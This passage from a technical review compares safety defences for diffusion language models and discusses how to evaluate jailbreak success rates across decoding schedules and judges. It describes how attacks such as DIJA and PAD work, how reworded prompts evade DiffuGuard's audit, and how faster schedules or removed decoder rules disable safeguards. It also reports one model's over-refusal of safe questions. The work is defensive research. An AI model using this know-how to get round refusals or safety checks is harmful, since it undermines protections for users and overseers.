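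The table gives LLaDA's attack success rates in percent. The reminder is a system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests.

| Attack | No defence | DiffuGuard | Reminder | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 23.95 | 21.00 | 16.00 | 8.50 |
| AutoDAN | 39.23 | 31.54 | 20.77 | 16.73 |
| PAD | 93.65 | 59.62 | 30.58 | 24.42 |
| DIJA | 98.65 | 51.92 | 97.50 | 39.04 |

On LLaDA, the reminder alone did better than DiffuGuard against every attack except DIJA. Li and colleagues' main result, a drop in the average attack success rate from 47.9 to 14.7 percent across four models and six attacks, comes from using DiffuGuard and the reminder together. DiffuGuard alone lowered the average to 27.8 percent, and the reminder alone lowered it to about 33. DiffuGuard worked best on Dream, where it cut DIJA's success rate from 99.23 to 6.94 percent without the reminder.

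The repair's effectiveness depends heavily on how much of the block it reopens. PAD still succeeded against LLaDA 88 percent of the time when the program reopened 75 percent of the block, compared with 31 percent when it reopened 95 percent. Much of the protection seems to come from discarding nearly the whole block. An attacker who knows about the audit can also evade it. After another language model reworded the PAD prompts to keep the divergence low, the reworded prompts succeeded against LLaDA with both defences 65.58 percent of the time, and against Dream 84.62 percent.

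### Committing a refusal word before it fades

Wang and colleagues found that refusal words often lead briefly in unsafe responses without ever being committed. Their method, refusal-aware early commitment, makes the program commit such a word while it is still available. During the first eight steps, the program watches the first eight positions. At each one that is still masked, it adds up the probability of the listed refusal tokens, $m_{\text{ref}}$, and of ten compliance words such as "sure" and "step", $m_{\text{cmp}}$. It then checks three conditions:

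1. $m_{\text{ref}}$ is at least 0.0059 for LLaDA or 0.0022 for Dream, values that refusal tokens rarely reach on harmless programming tasks.
2. $m_{\text{ref}}$ exceeds $m_{\text{cmp}}$ by at least 0.001.
3. A refusal token is among the ten most probable tokens at that position.

If all three hold at the same position for three steps in a row, the program commits the most probable refusal token there. It does this at most twice per response.

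These thresholds are low. The conditions hold when "To" has a probability of 0.50 at some position, "sorry" has 0.01 and the compliance words have almost nothing, because "To" isn't on the compliance list. The three-step wait and the small window are the main protection against false alarms. Accuracy on GSM8K and on AGNews, a news classification task, fell by at most half a point. Wang and colleagues report no over-refusal benchmark, which is where false alarms would be easiest to see.

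The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Requests | LLaDA | LLaDA, early commitment | Dream | Dream, early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 0.00 |
| HarmBench | 28.75 | 23.25 | 10.00 | 5.25 |
| JailbreakBench with DIJA | 8.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| HarmBench with DIJA | 40.50 | 34.00 | 26.50 | 12.75 |

The slight worsening on StrongREJECT is one request out of 313. Dream's improvement on HarmBench with DIJA is far too large to be due to chance, if the test used HarmBench's usual 400 requests. LLaDA's improvements are less certain, at a little under two standard errors in both HarmBench rows. Against PAIR, LLaDA's rate fell from 48 to 36 percent.

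One of the method's sensitivity tests casts doubt on the smaller gains. Wang and colleagues shortened the early window from eight steps to two but still required three consecutive steps. Under the published algorithm, the rule can never act with those settings, yet DIJA's success rate on JailbreakBench was 5 percent, compared with 8 percent for the undefended model. Either the test used different settings from those described, or chance can produce a 3-point difference on 100 requests, which is larger than the 2-point gain in the main results.

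Because the method counts steps and positions, a faster schedule could disable it. The method can intervene no earlier than the third step. Before that step, a program that commits two tokens per step has committed four, and one that commits eight per step has committed 16. If the order is close to left to right, those 16 tokens include all eight watched positions, so the method has nothing left to act on.

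### Trying greedy decoding first

Left-to-right models need a different safeguard, since their main problem is that random sampling at a high temperature loses refusals that greedy decoding would give. Howard and colleagues proposed refusal-gated decoding, which uses greedy decoding as a test:

1. The program starts a greedy response and, after each token, compares the text with a list of known refusal openings.
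2. As soon as the text no longer matches any opening, the program discards it and samples a response from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
3. If the text still matches when the greedy response ends, the program returns that response.

If $R(x)$ is 1 when prompt $x$ passes the test as a refusal, $g(x)$ is the greedy response and $S_T(x)$ is an ordinary sample at temperature $T$, the output is

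$$Y(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } R(x) = 1 \\ S_T(x) & \text{if } R(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

Since $R$ depends only on the prompt and the test text is discarded, every prompt that fails the test gets exactly the same distribution of responses as it would without the safeguard. Neither of the diffusion defences above has this property.

The test adds little time because most answers stop resembling a refusal within a few tokens. For prompts that the model doesn't refuse, the median response time rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percent across seven models. Writing out a full greedy response first would nearly double the response time. In a variant, a small classifier uses the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt to skip the test in clear cases, which cuts the extra time to at most 0.5 percent.

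At a temperature of 2.0, ordinary sampling kept 91.9 percent of greedy refusals on average, and refusal-gated decoding kept 98.3 percent. The gain is larger when someone repeats a request. Over ten tries, ordinary sampling lost between 14.5 and 38.2 percent of greedy refusals at least once, depending on the model, while refusal-gated decoding lost between 1.5 and 11.9 percent. Once the program recognizes a refusal, repeating the request doesn't help, because greedy decoding gives the same response every time, apart from small rounding differences.

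The remaining losses come from refusals with unusual openings. The list missed 20 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, but about 80 percent of the sampled responses to those prompts were still refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B, it missed 2.5 percent, but 40 percent of those turned into non-refusals.

Howard and colleagues also tried classifiers that read only the prompt and send anything suspicious to greedy decoding. The two best kept about as many refusals, but one of them diverted up to 77 percent of the JailbreakBench prompts that the model would have answered.

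Refusal-gated decoding doesn't help with harmful requests that the model already answers under greedy decoding, and it preserves needless refusals along with useful ones. Howard and colleagues think training or a separate moderation system should determine what the model refuses.

### Changing the predictions

Two methods from May 2026 alter the network's predictions while a diffusion model is running. One of them, *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026), adds a vector to the internal activations at masked positions to push the predictions towards refusal. The push grows stronger as the text so far looks more harmful. After the first block, a classifier with about 4,000 parameters checks the committed text. If it finds a problem, the program reopens the block, also masks 80 percent of the user's prompt, and generates the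 block again.

The method depends on masking most of the prompt, which is a drastic step. On JailbreakBench requests, DIJA succeeded 85.5 percent of the time against undefended LLaDA, 82.0 percent against a version of the method that left the prompt intact, and 63.4 percent against the full method. Averaged over three attacks, the success rate fell from 41.4 to 22.7 percent for LLaDA but only from 18.5 to 17.3 percent for Dream. The method needs 19.5 percent more computation.

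The other method works from examples of what to avoid. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, compare the partial response with up to 1,000 unsafe texts at each step, and build from them a prediction $p_u$ of what an unsafe text would say next. They then change the network's own prediction $p$ to

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p \left(\frac{p}{p_u}\right)^{\beta}$$

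where $\beta$ grows as the partial response comes to resemble the unsafe texts. Tokens that are typical of those texts lose probability.

This guidance worked best during roughly the first quarter of the steps and had little effect when applied only later. That agrees with what Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found by inserting refusal words. The guidance cut PAD's success rate against LLaDA from 45.6 to 29.6 percent, but DIJA's only from 59.5 to 57.4 percent. Guiding 64 of 256 steps made LLaDA about 18 percent slower.

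On WildJailbreak requests with no further attack, the guidance cut the share of LLaDA's responses containing a stock refusal phrase from 87.4 to 6.6 percent, while the attack success rate barely changed (4.6 to 4.2 percent). Someone who monitored only refusal phrases would conclude that the guidance had made the model much less safe. The model may have given harmless answers, refused in different words, or written text too poor to count as harmful. Yusuf and colleagues warn that their automatic judges may be sensitive to style, and describe the method as a complementary safeguard, not a safety certificate.

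### Results under other schedules

The developers of these defences mostly varied the settings of the defence itself and kept the decoding schedule fixed.

| Defence | Decoding settings varied | Own settings varied |
|---|---|---|
| DiffuGuard | Temperature (five values, results pooled) | Noise, audit threshold, share reopened |
| Early commitment | None | Windows, margin, persistence, token lists |
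| Refusal-gated decoding | Temperature (three values) | Use of internal activations |
| Steering and remasking | None | Detector timing, share of prompt masked |
| Safety-aware denoiser | None for the same attack | Strength, guided steps, unsafe texts |

Tests by other groups provide some evidence of how DiffuGuard performs under a different schedule. Lee and colleagues kept Li and colleagues' response length of 128 but doubled the steps to 128, lowered the temperature from 0.5 to 0.2 and used blocks of 32. On JailbreakBench requests, DiffuGuard cut LLaDA's average rate only from 41.4 to 33.5 percent. It raised Dream's rate from 18.5 to 42.2 percent, and around 90 percent of Dream's responses were empty, repetitive or full of stray symbols.

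Block length could explain part of the weaker result on LLaDA. DiffuGuard repairs only the first block, which was the whole response in Li and colleagues' tests but is only a quarter of it with blocks of 32 tokens. The results on Dream might come from the repair undoing refusals. One of Lee and colleagues' attacks never succeeded against undefended Dream but succeeded 35.4 percent of the time with DiffuGuard running.

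We can't attribute the difference in results to the schedule alone, because the requests and judges also differed. Yusuf and colleagues used Li and colleagues' schedule with a different judge and got mixed results. DiffuGuard cut DIJA's success rate against Dream from 61.7 to 6.4 percent, but against LLaDA only from 59.5 to 51.7 percent, and it didn't reduce PAD's success rate against either model. A deployer therefore can't assume that DiffuGuard's published gains will carry over to a new setup.

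Lee and colleagues' detector also depends on block length, because it runs after the first block is complete. When they moved it from a quarter of the way through the response to the end, DIJA's success rate against Dream rose from 59.3 to 76 percent. A deployer who switches from blocks of 32 to a single block of 128 would cause the same delay without changing the safeguard.

### Who keeps the safeguard running?

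A faster decoder usually comes with its own rule for selecting positions, which is the part DiffuGuard modifies, so combining the two isn't simple. Suppose a fast decoder commits every position whose score exceeds 0.9. With DiffuGuard's noise at its starting value for LLaDA, a position with a confidence of 0.95 would pass at the first step only 22 percent of the time. Much of the speed would be lost, so the easy choice is to drop the noise.

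The metrics an engineer usually monitors would show no downside to removing DiffuGuard, and LLaDA regains three points of GSM8K accuracy without it. Anyone who downloads the weights and runs them with a standard program also runs the model without DiffuGuard, because the safeguard isn't included in the download.

These weaknesses largely disappear for a provider that hosts its model. Users can't reach the decoder, so a rule there is as hard for them to remove as a safeguard in the weights. The provider can also change the rule much more easily. Howard and colleagues can cover a newly discovered refusal wording by adding a line to a list, and Yusuf and colleagues can add examples of a new kind of harm to their unsafe texts. If an update causes trouble, the provider can reverse it at once. Retraining can be quick too (MOSA took 12 minutes), but it changes the model's behaviour on every request,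 so the provider has to test its general abilities again.

### Weights, decoder or filter

A provider can also leave the model and decoder unchanged and add a filter, a separate model that reads the finished response and blocks it if it is harmful. The table compares how the three kinds of safeguard hold up when decoding changes. Several entries are inferences from how the safeguards work, because nobody seems to have tested all three side by side.

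| Change | Training in the weights | Rule in the decoder | Filter on finished text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different unmasking order | Survives in part; A2D's rates still vary | Depends on which positions the rule watches | Survives |
| Fewer steps | Untested | May act too late or not at all | Survives |
| Higher temperature | Weakens | Survives with refusal-gated decoding | Mostly survives |
| Many tries | Each try can fail | Recognized greedy refusals hold | Each try can slip through |
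| New decoding program | Remains | Disappears unless someone adds it again | Remains if the new program still calls it |
| User runs a private copy | Remains | User can leave it out | User can leave it out |

A filter withstands changes of schedule best because it checks only the text, so identical texts get the same result however the model produced them. But its protection depends on how accurately it classifies text. In Li and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard, a model built for this kind of filtering, flagged about a third as many of LLaDA's WildJailbreak responses as human reviewers did. By that measure, it would have let through about two-thirds of the unsafe responses. The reviewers flagged every response that didn't try to refuse, so some of the ones they flagged may have been harmless. Llama Guard and the reviewers were much closer on PAD's more blatant outputs, flagging 86.54 and 91.5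 percent.

A filter's misses also add up over repeated tries. If 1 percent of a model's responses are harmful and the filter misses a tenth of those, the chance that at least one gets through in 100 independent tries is about 10 percent, compared with 63 percent without a filter. In practice, harmful responses to the same request resemble each other, so the filter may miss all of them or none.

A filter that waits for the finished text delays the response. Some filters for left-to-right models avoid this by scoring the text as each token appears and stopping generation partway. A diffusion model's unfinished text has gaps, and the schedule determines where they are. A filter that reads such text would have to handle different gaps under each schedule so, unlike a filter on finished text, it would depend on the schedule.

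## What should a safety evaluation vary and report?

Published attack success rates can differ by a factor of ten for the same model and the same attack. Jeung et al., Wang et al. and Li et al. all tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct with DIJA, the attack that supplies text with masked gaps. The first four rows of the table give their success rates in percent, and the remaining rows give the conditions each paper states.

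| | Jeung and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 82.9 | 40.5 | Not tested |
| StrongREJECT | 82.1 | 8.6 | Not tested |
| JailbreakBench | 87.5 | 8.0 | Not tested |
| AdvBench | 86.7 | Not tested | 98.65 |
| Judge | Not stated | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
| Response length | 512 | Not stated | 128 |
| Steps | Not stated | Not stated | 64 |
| Temperature | Not stated | Not stated | 0.5 |

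The HarmBench gap between 82.9 and 40.5 percent could come from different decoding schedules, judges, response lengths or attack texts. The missing entries make it impossible to separate these causes.

The choice of judge probably explains little of the gap on JailbreakBench. Wang and colleagues had a second classifier and two people label the same LLaDA responses as Llama Guard. These three judges rated 12 to 14 percent of the responses harmful, compared with 8 percent for Llama Guard, and all four figures are far below 87.5 percent. Which text the judge reads may matter more. A DIJA response includes words the attacker wrote, so a judge that reads the whole response may call it harmful regardless of what the model added.

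Short responses don't guarantee a low attack success rate, since Lee and colleagues measured 85.5 percent on JailbreakBench with only 128 positions. Differences in the attack prompts are a more likely reason that reported rates vary. Another language model writes these prompts (GPT-4o-mini in Li and colleagues' tests), so two groups that both report "DIJA" may have used quite different ones.

The choice of requests alone can have a large effect. Li and colleagues ran PAD, the other attack that places text among the masks, on two request sets and scored the responses from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT's method. LLaDA's average score was 0.71 on AdvBench and 0.35 on HarmBench, while Dream's was 0.63 on AdvBench and 0.03 on HarmBench. A reader who saw only the HarmBench score would conclude that PAD hardly works on Dream.

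Reported success rates also differ for attacks that only reword the request. For ReNeLLM against LLaDA, Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 0.33 percent, Jeung and colleagues 56.5 percent, and Yamabe and Sakuma 92.7 percent. For PAIR, part of the difference between 77.5 and 48 percent may come from the number of attempts, since Jeung and colleagues ran five parallel streams of three attempts and Wang and colleagues ran three streams of three.

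Decoding may still account for part of these gaps, because results also differ on tests that involve no attack and leave little room for dispute in grading. On GSM8K, whose answers are numbers, Li and colleagues report 74.68 percent for LLaDA and 77.48 percent for Dream, while Wang and colleagues report 54.66 and 29.34 percent. Differences that large must come mostly from the schedule, response length or prompt format each group used.

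Even within one paper, it can be unclear which settings produced which results. The appendix of Li and colleagues' paper lists two configurations for their analysis of LLaDA, one greedy with 128 steps and one at a temperature of 0.5 with 64 steps. According to a caption, the whole analysis of random selection used the greedy configuration, but according to the text, only one figure did. If the caption is right, the difference in settings could explain why the introduction and the main results give different numbers for the benefit of random selection on WildJailbreak.

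An evaluation should publish the exact requests and attack texts, the number of attempts, every decoding setting, the version of the decoding program, and the judge's instructions. Publishing these details takes almost no effort, and without them nobody can tell whether a new figure contradicts an old one.

### Two judges, one set of responses

In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested Dream on 100 HarmBench requests with 128 steps, with and without the DiffuGuard defence. HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3 labelled the same complete responses. The table gives the percentage each classifier labelled harmful and the perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text.

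| Attack and decoder | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIJA, no defence | 82.0 | 80.7 | 11.4 |
| DIJA, DiffuGuard | 33.3 | 84.0 | 537 |
| PAD, no defence | 51.7 | 64.0 | 8.5 |
| PAD, DiffuGuard | 12.0 | 70.0 | 687 |

DiffuGuard prevented more than half of the successful attacks when responses were scored with the HarmBench classifier, but none when they were scored with Llama Guard. The perplexity suggests that this may be because some responses were scrambled fragments of a dangerous answer. The HarmBench classifier tests whether a response does what the request asked, so it can pass over such fragments even when Llama Guard flags them as unsafe content. An evaluator has to decide whether to measure compliance with the request or unsafe content, and should report both when the results diverge this much.

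High overall agreement between judges can hide a disagreement about the harmful responses. Larsen had two judges, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label 35,005 responses from two left-to-right models. They agreed on 89.1 percent. But most responses were plain refusals, so judges who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

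where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here $p_e$ is 71 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.62. Claude labelled 2,915 responses as full compliance, and the Llama judge gave the same label to only 1,417 of them, or 49 percent. It called 940 of the others refusals. Depending on the judge, these models fully complied 5.6 or 8.3 percent of the time.

Judges can also err in opposite directions on the same text. Llama Guard flagged 70.4 percent of Dream's responses to PAD, while GPT-4o-mini flagged 99.2 percent. Li and colleagues checked 200 of the responses by hand and judged 90 percent unsafe.

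A judge's errors distort a comparison between schedules mainly when the error rate changes with the schedule. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless responses at the default temperature and 6 percent at a higher one, where the wording is stranger. The measured harmful rate will then rise by about 4 points even if the model refuses as often as before. People should therefore check the judge on a sample of responses from both the default and the most extreme settings. With 200 responses per setting and a harmful rate of 20 percent, the check has a standard error of 2.8 points, which is small enough to reveal a judge that fails badly at one setting.

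### Telling a refusal from broken text

A schedule that ruins the text also lowers most attack success rates, so an evaluator has to measure quality at every setting. Those measurements should cover harmful requests as well as harmless ones, because quality can collapse on the harmful ones alone. Yusuf and colleagues applied an adapted version of Lee and colleagues' steering method to LLaDA's base model, which had to continue passages from a collection of toxic text. The share of unsafe continuations fell from 38.6 to 22.4 percent. Perplexity rose only from 17.5 to 21.6 on harmless passages, but from 21.1 to 225 on harmful ones. Someone who checked only the harmless passages would have concluded that the method made the output safer and kept it fluent.

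Perplexity also fails to flag repetitive and empty responses. A response that repeats one phrase over and over has low perplexity because it is easy to predict, and an empty response has no perplexity. Counting these responses separately catches both problems.

The evaluation should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests at each setting. Yusuf and colleagues found that Dream refused 55.5 percent of the safe questions in XSTest. One version of their guidance method cut this to 17.9 percent, but harmful responses to the matching unsafe questions rose from 0 to 6.9 percent. Changing the decoding schedule could have the same effect, and a tester who measured only one of these rates would miss the tradeoff.

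A safety evaluation could use separate labels for refusals, harmless answers, harmful answers and broken text. The usual attack success rate counts all of these except harmful answers as "safe".

### How many responses does each request need?

Most benchmarks draw one response per request. Larsen found that many requests get different verdicts from run to run. To test smaller samples, he took Llama-3.1-8B's five responses to each request at one temperature and treated the majority label as correct. The table shows how often one response, or the majority of three, matched that label.

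| Temperature | One response | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

When he pooled all 20 responses from the four temperatures, one response matched the overall majority 92.5 percent of the time, three matched 95.1 percent and ten matched 97.8 percent. He recommends sampling one response with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at high ones, and ten when an evaluation pools temperatures.

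These are best read as minimums. The three sampled responses are among the five whose majority label is treated as the truth, which raises the agreement. The majority label is also a lenient target for safety. If a model refuses a request three times and complies twice, the majority label is "refusal", and a single refusal counts as a correct measurement. An evaluator who wants to know whether a request ever succeeds needs far more responses. If the model complies 10 percent of the time, three responses have a 73 percent chance of missing it, and ten have a 35 percent chance.

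No number of refusals proves that the failure rate is zero, but it does set an upper limit. Setting $(1-p)^n$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all come out clean, to 5 percent and solving for the failure rate $p$ gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The DIJA attack failed on all 160 HarmBench requests against the A2D-trained version of Dream. With 95 percent confidence, this rules out a success rate above about 1.9 percent for similar requests under the same schedule. Jeung and colleagues would have needed about 3,000 requests without a successful attack to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 percent.

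Repeated responses to one request add less than new requests do, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between two responses to the same request is $\rho$, then $m$ responses to each of $k$ requests carry as much information about the average rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 160 requests, three responses each and a correlation of 0.5, the 480 responses are worth 240. An evaluator with a fixed budget gets a more precise average from more requests, and a better view of rare failures on each request from more responses.

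### A design and what it costs

Suppose an evaluator of a diffusion model wants to test five unmasking orders, three step counts, three temperatures and two response lengths. Testing every combination requires 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 settings. With 160 requests per setting and three responses per request, the evaluator would need 43,200 responses.

Changing one variable at a time from the default needs fewer responses. The evaluation then covers the default plus four other orders, two other step counts, two other temperatures and one other length, for a total of 10 settings and 4,800 responses.

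The two designs differ more in computation than in number of responses, because the network runs once per step. With lengths of 256 and 1,024 positions, and one, two or four tokens per step (one is the default), the full design needs about 16.1 million runs of the network and the smaller one about 1.4 million. A third of the smaller design's runs are for its single setting with long responses. Fixing the tokens per step instead of the total number of steps separates the effect of length from the effect of committing more tokens at once.

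A small team could run even the full design. Larsen, working alone, generated and judged 70,080 responses for his study of left-to-right models.

Varying one setting at a time misses failures that appear only when two settings change together. In the made-up example of a refusal that depends on the starting point, suppose the default is to fill the opening first at a temperature of 1. Changing only the order leaves the refusal rate at 55 percent, and changing only to greedy decoding raises it to 100 percent, but making both changes lowers it to zero.

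Since theory predicts that order and temperature interact, an evaluator could test those two in every combination and vary the rest one at a time. This adds eight settings, for a total of 18 and 8,640 responses, a fifth of the full design. This smaller design would still miss other interactions, for example between step count and length.

Even a large evaluation can't compare unmasking orders well without long blocks and requests whose success rates are well away from 0 and 100 percent. Reopening is worth testing as a separate setting, which would add 480 responses, because the evidence on it is so limited. The settings to test also depend on the model. Yusuf and colleagues describe uniform-state diffusion models, which have no mask symbol and can change any token at any step, so there is no unmasking order to test and reopening is always on.

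For A2D-trained models, an evaluator could take one safety measurement with a single run of the network per request, before most of the decoding schedule takes effect. Jeung and colleagues read the probability of the end-of-text token at the first position of a blank response and stop generating if it exceeds a threshold. At that point the program hasn't yet chosen an order, a number of tokens to commit or a random draw, so response length is the only setting that can affect the reading. With a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA-1.5 rejected AdvBench requests six times as fast and rejected 1.6 percent of XSTest's harmless questions. It is a poor test of how the model handles disguised requests, which the model may detect as harmful only after it has started to answer.

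The analysis should compare settings request by request. Suppose that, with one response to each of 160 requests, a new order makes 20 safe responses harmful and 8 harmful ones safe. The rate rises by 12 requests, or 7.5 points. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that changed in each direction, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which here is 3.3 points, so the rise is 2.3 standard errors. If the evaluator had only the two totals, and both were near 50 percent, the standard error would be 5.6 points and the same rise could easily pass for chance. Yusuf and colleagues report one of their results this way. A version of their method lowered PAD's success rate against Dream by 9.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 15.7.

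### Three numbers instead of one

An evaluation could report three figures instead of a single attack success rate: the rate at the default setting, the range over all tested settings, and the rate at the worst setting that still produces usable text. For the A2D-trained LLaDA under PAIR, with only the decoding order varied, these figures would be 12.5 percent, 8.8 to 22.5 percent, and 22.5 percent. The last is the rate for left-to-right order, assuming that order produces usable text.

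The evaluator should define "usable" before seeing the results. For example, a setting could count as usable if it keeps at least 90 percent of the default accuracy on a benchmark such as GSM8K and produces broken responses to no more than a few percent of the harmful requests. Random selection would fail the accuracy test for LLaDA in Li and colleagues' experiments, since it kept only 86 percent of the original GSM8K accuracy. The published table should still include the excluded settings, because some harmful answers are short enough to remain understandable in poor text.

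The worst of several results also exaggerates the risk. If ten settings had the same true rate, the highest of the ten measurements would average about 1.5 standard errors above it. At a rate near 50 percent, with three responses to each of 160 requests, this bias is between 3.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on how strongly the responses to a request are correlated. Testing the worst setting again on fresh requests removes the bias but requires another 480 responses.

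### Can a provider answer for other people's decoders?

Official practice already covers part of this. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, logs generation settings such as temperature for each run and can repeat every request a chosen number of times. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further for models with systemic risk. Its signatories agree to draw out a model's abilities with up-to-date methods, including changes to the computation it uses at run time, and to match what a realistic attacker could do. For a model with public weights, a realistic attacker can change the decoder. But the EU presumes systemic risk only above a threshold of training computation, and LLaDA and Dream fall far below it.

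A provider of open weights can fairly object that the number of possible decoders is unlimited, so someone will always write a new selection rule after the evaluation is finished. Anyone who wants harmful output can also retrain the model to stop refusing, which makes a careful study of unmasking orders seem irrelevant.

The objection is right about determined attackers, but many schedule changes come from deployers who only want a faster model and would prefer to keep its refusals. They can't tell from a single attack success rate whether their new settings are safe, but they could check those settings against a stated range of tested ones. The developer of an A2D-trained model could write that its refusals held up well in five unmasking orders and at several response lengths, and that nobody has tested higher temperatures, several tokens per step or ordinary reopening. A deployer who plans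 to commit eight tokens per step would then know to test that setting first.

A company that hosts its own model has less excuse, because it needs to test only the schedules it actually runs.
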